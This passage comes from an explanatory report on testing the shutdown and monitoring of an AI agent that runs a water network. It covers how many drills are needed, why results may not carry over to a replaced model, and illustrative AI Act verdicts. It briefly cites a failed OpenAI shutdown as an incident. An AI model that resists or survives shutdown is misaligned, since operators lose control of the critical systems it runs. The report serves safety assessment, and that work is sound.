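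Evidence on whole systems comes mainly from events that were not planned as tests. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which Perez describes, shows that the developer's stop worked, but not whether its customers' systems failed safely when the models stopped replying. The power cut in San Francisco and OpenAI's failed shutdown provide more operational detail, but single incidents can't establish a failure rate.

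An assessor therefore has no industry norm to compare the water company's results with. Developers have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they could still publish how many drills they ran, how many failed and how long the slowest stop took.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a shutdown fails on a share p of demands, and each test is independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the company has to run enough tests that a mechanism failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

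(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For 1%, this gives 298.1, so the company needs 299 tests without a failure. Dividing three by p gives nearly the same answer. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each test takes five minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 days, day and night |
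| 0.01% | 29,956 | 104 days, day and night |

The company has to set the number of tests in advance. A mechanism that fails on exactly 1% of demands has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests, so a company that kept repeating the series would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one series with no failures in ten attempts. To allow for one failure, it can plan for 473 tests from the start.

A mechanism that is only slightly better than the target will probably fail the test too. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Developers who want to demonstrate a failure rate of at most 1% should therefore build a mechanism that fails about a tenth as often.

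Tests in quick succession also cannot reveal faults that develop slowly. If staff operate a relay 299 times in one weekend, they learn that the design works, but little about whether the relay will have seized eight months later. To judge that, they need failure records from similar relays and regular tests through the year.

The handover also has to be fast enough every time. TR 5469 gives the example of repeating a stopping function's final on-site test to show that its measurements stay within a set limit. The water company should record how long every handover takes and count a late one as a failure.

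The same arithmetic applies to the trigger. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous commands, the company must test it on 299 dangerous commands that represent what the agent might send. Slight variations on one command provide little more evidence than a single test. To measure false trips, the company can run the agent for a year without letting it control anything, which supplies more than three million ordinary commands.

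### Why results may not carry over

These figures apply only to conditions like those in the tests. The statistical methods in TR 5469 assume that test data resemble real use closely enough. If the company runs its 299 tests on quiet nights, they don't cover the morning peak. If it spreads them over six conditions, each gets about 50. Fifty tests without a failure show only that the failure rate in that condition is below about 6%. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests testing rare but damaging events more often than they occur in real use, in proportion to their risk. For the water network, that means extra tests with burst mains and fires.

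Replacing the model does not invalidate tests of the relay and the button if nobody has changed those parts, but the trigger's error rates may no longer hold, because the new model can make different mistakes. When Almohammadi and colleagues applied their mechanism to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 harmful tasks, it improved the refusal rate of only two, in one case from 84.1% to 90.9%. Both already refused more than 80% of the tasks without it. The recordings show only what the mechanism would have done, but they are a good reason not to assume that a safeguard developed with one model will help with another.

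A new model may also send dangerous commands more often. If the water agent sent 30 a year instead of three, the two-stage trigger would miss about one a year instead of one in 11 years, even if its error rates stayed the same. The company would need a trigger that caught a larger share of dangerous commands to keep misses at one in 11 years.

The company should therefore repeat some tests after every update. A reasonable minimum is the full list of injected faults, one test of each stop path, and a few hundred recorded dangerous commands run in the simulation. A new model should also spend a week proposing settings without controlling anything, and the company should repeat the full rehearsal if the handover changes. The company needs to know when an update happens, so its contract should require the developer to announce changes to a hosted model, and the agent's program should block any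 version that nobody has tested.

### The verdict on the water network

The water company's main design hands control to the conventional controller through the relay. It has a two-stage trigger, a button in the control room, and a valve that takes two minutes to close. The verdicts below treat the AI Act's duties as already in force, and the test results are illustrative.

| Requirement | Evidence offered | Verdict |
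|---|---|---|
| A person can interrupt the agent (AI Act, Article 14) | The button worked in all 60 tests, including unannounced ones at night | Pass |
| The agent halts in a safe state (Article 14) | The controller ran the network for a week, including the morning peaks | Pass |
| Resilience to faults (Article 15) | Every injected fault produced the planned response | Pass |
| Resilience to attack (Article 15) | Forged commands failed, but nobody has tested the monitor's new network connection | Undecided |
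| The deployer can suspend use (Article 26) | Operators can hand over at any hour, and the controller can run indefinitely | Pass |
| Critical operations continue (CISA guidance) | Pressure stayed within the permitted band throughout the rehearsal | Pass |
| The safe state comes within the hazard time | The slowest of 299 handovers took 31 seconds, against 120 | Pass |
| The shutdown fails on fewer than 0.1% of demands (the company's own target) | 299 tests without a failure, which supports only 1% | Undecided |
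| The results apply to the model in service | The provider replaced the model last month and has not retested the trigger | Undecided |

The pass for resilience to faults is a judgement, because Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. A harmonised standard may set a firmer test. The provider could settle the three undecided entries with more testing. Until it does, the agent should only suggest settings.

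A cheaper design freezes every pump and valve in place when the monitor detects a dangerous command. It has no button for the operators and no fallback, and its documents define the safe state as "agent disconnected". It keeps the original valve, which closes in 40 seconds.

| Requirement | Evidence offered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes within the hazard time | The valve stopped moving within 10 seconds in all 299 tests | Pass |
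| A person can interrupt the agent (Article 14) | Only the monitor can stop it; operators have to phone the provider | Fail |
| The agent halts in a safe state (Article 14) | The documents do not cover the state of the network, and the tanks overflow or run dry within hours | Fail |
| Resilience to faults (Article 15) | Every injected fault stopped the agent, but nothing takes over | Undecided |
| Critical operations continue (CISA guidance) | The water keeps flowing, but nothing adjusts to demand | Fail |

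A button would let the operators stop the agent, but pressing it would freeze the network in the same unsafe state, so the company also needs the conventional controller. The company could keep the fast freeze as the first step of the handover, which would stop the valve within 10 seconds and give the controller more time to take over.
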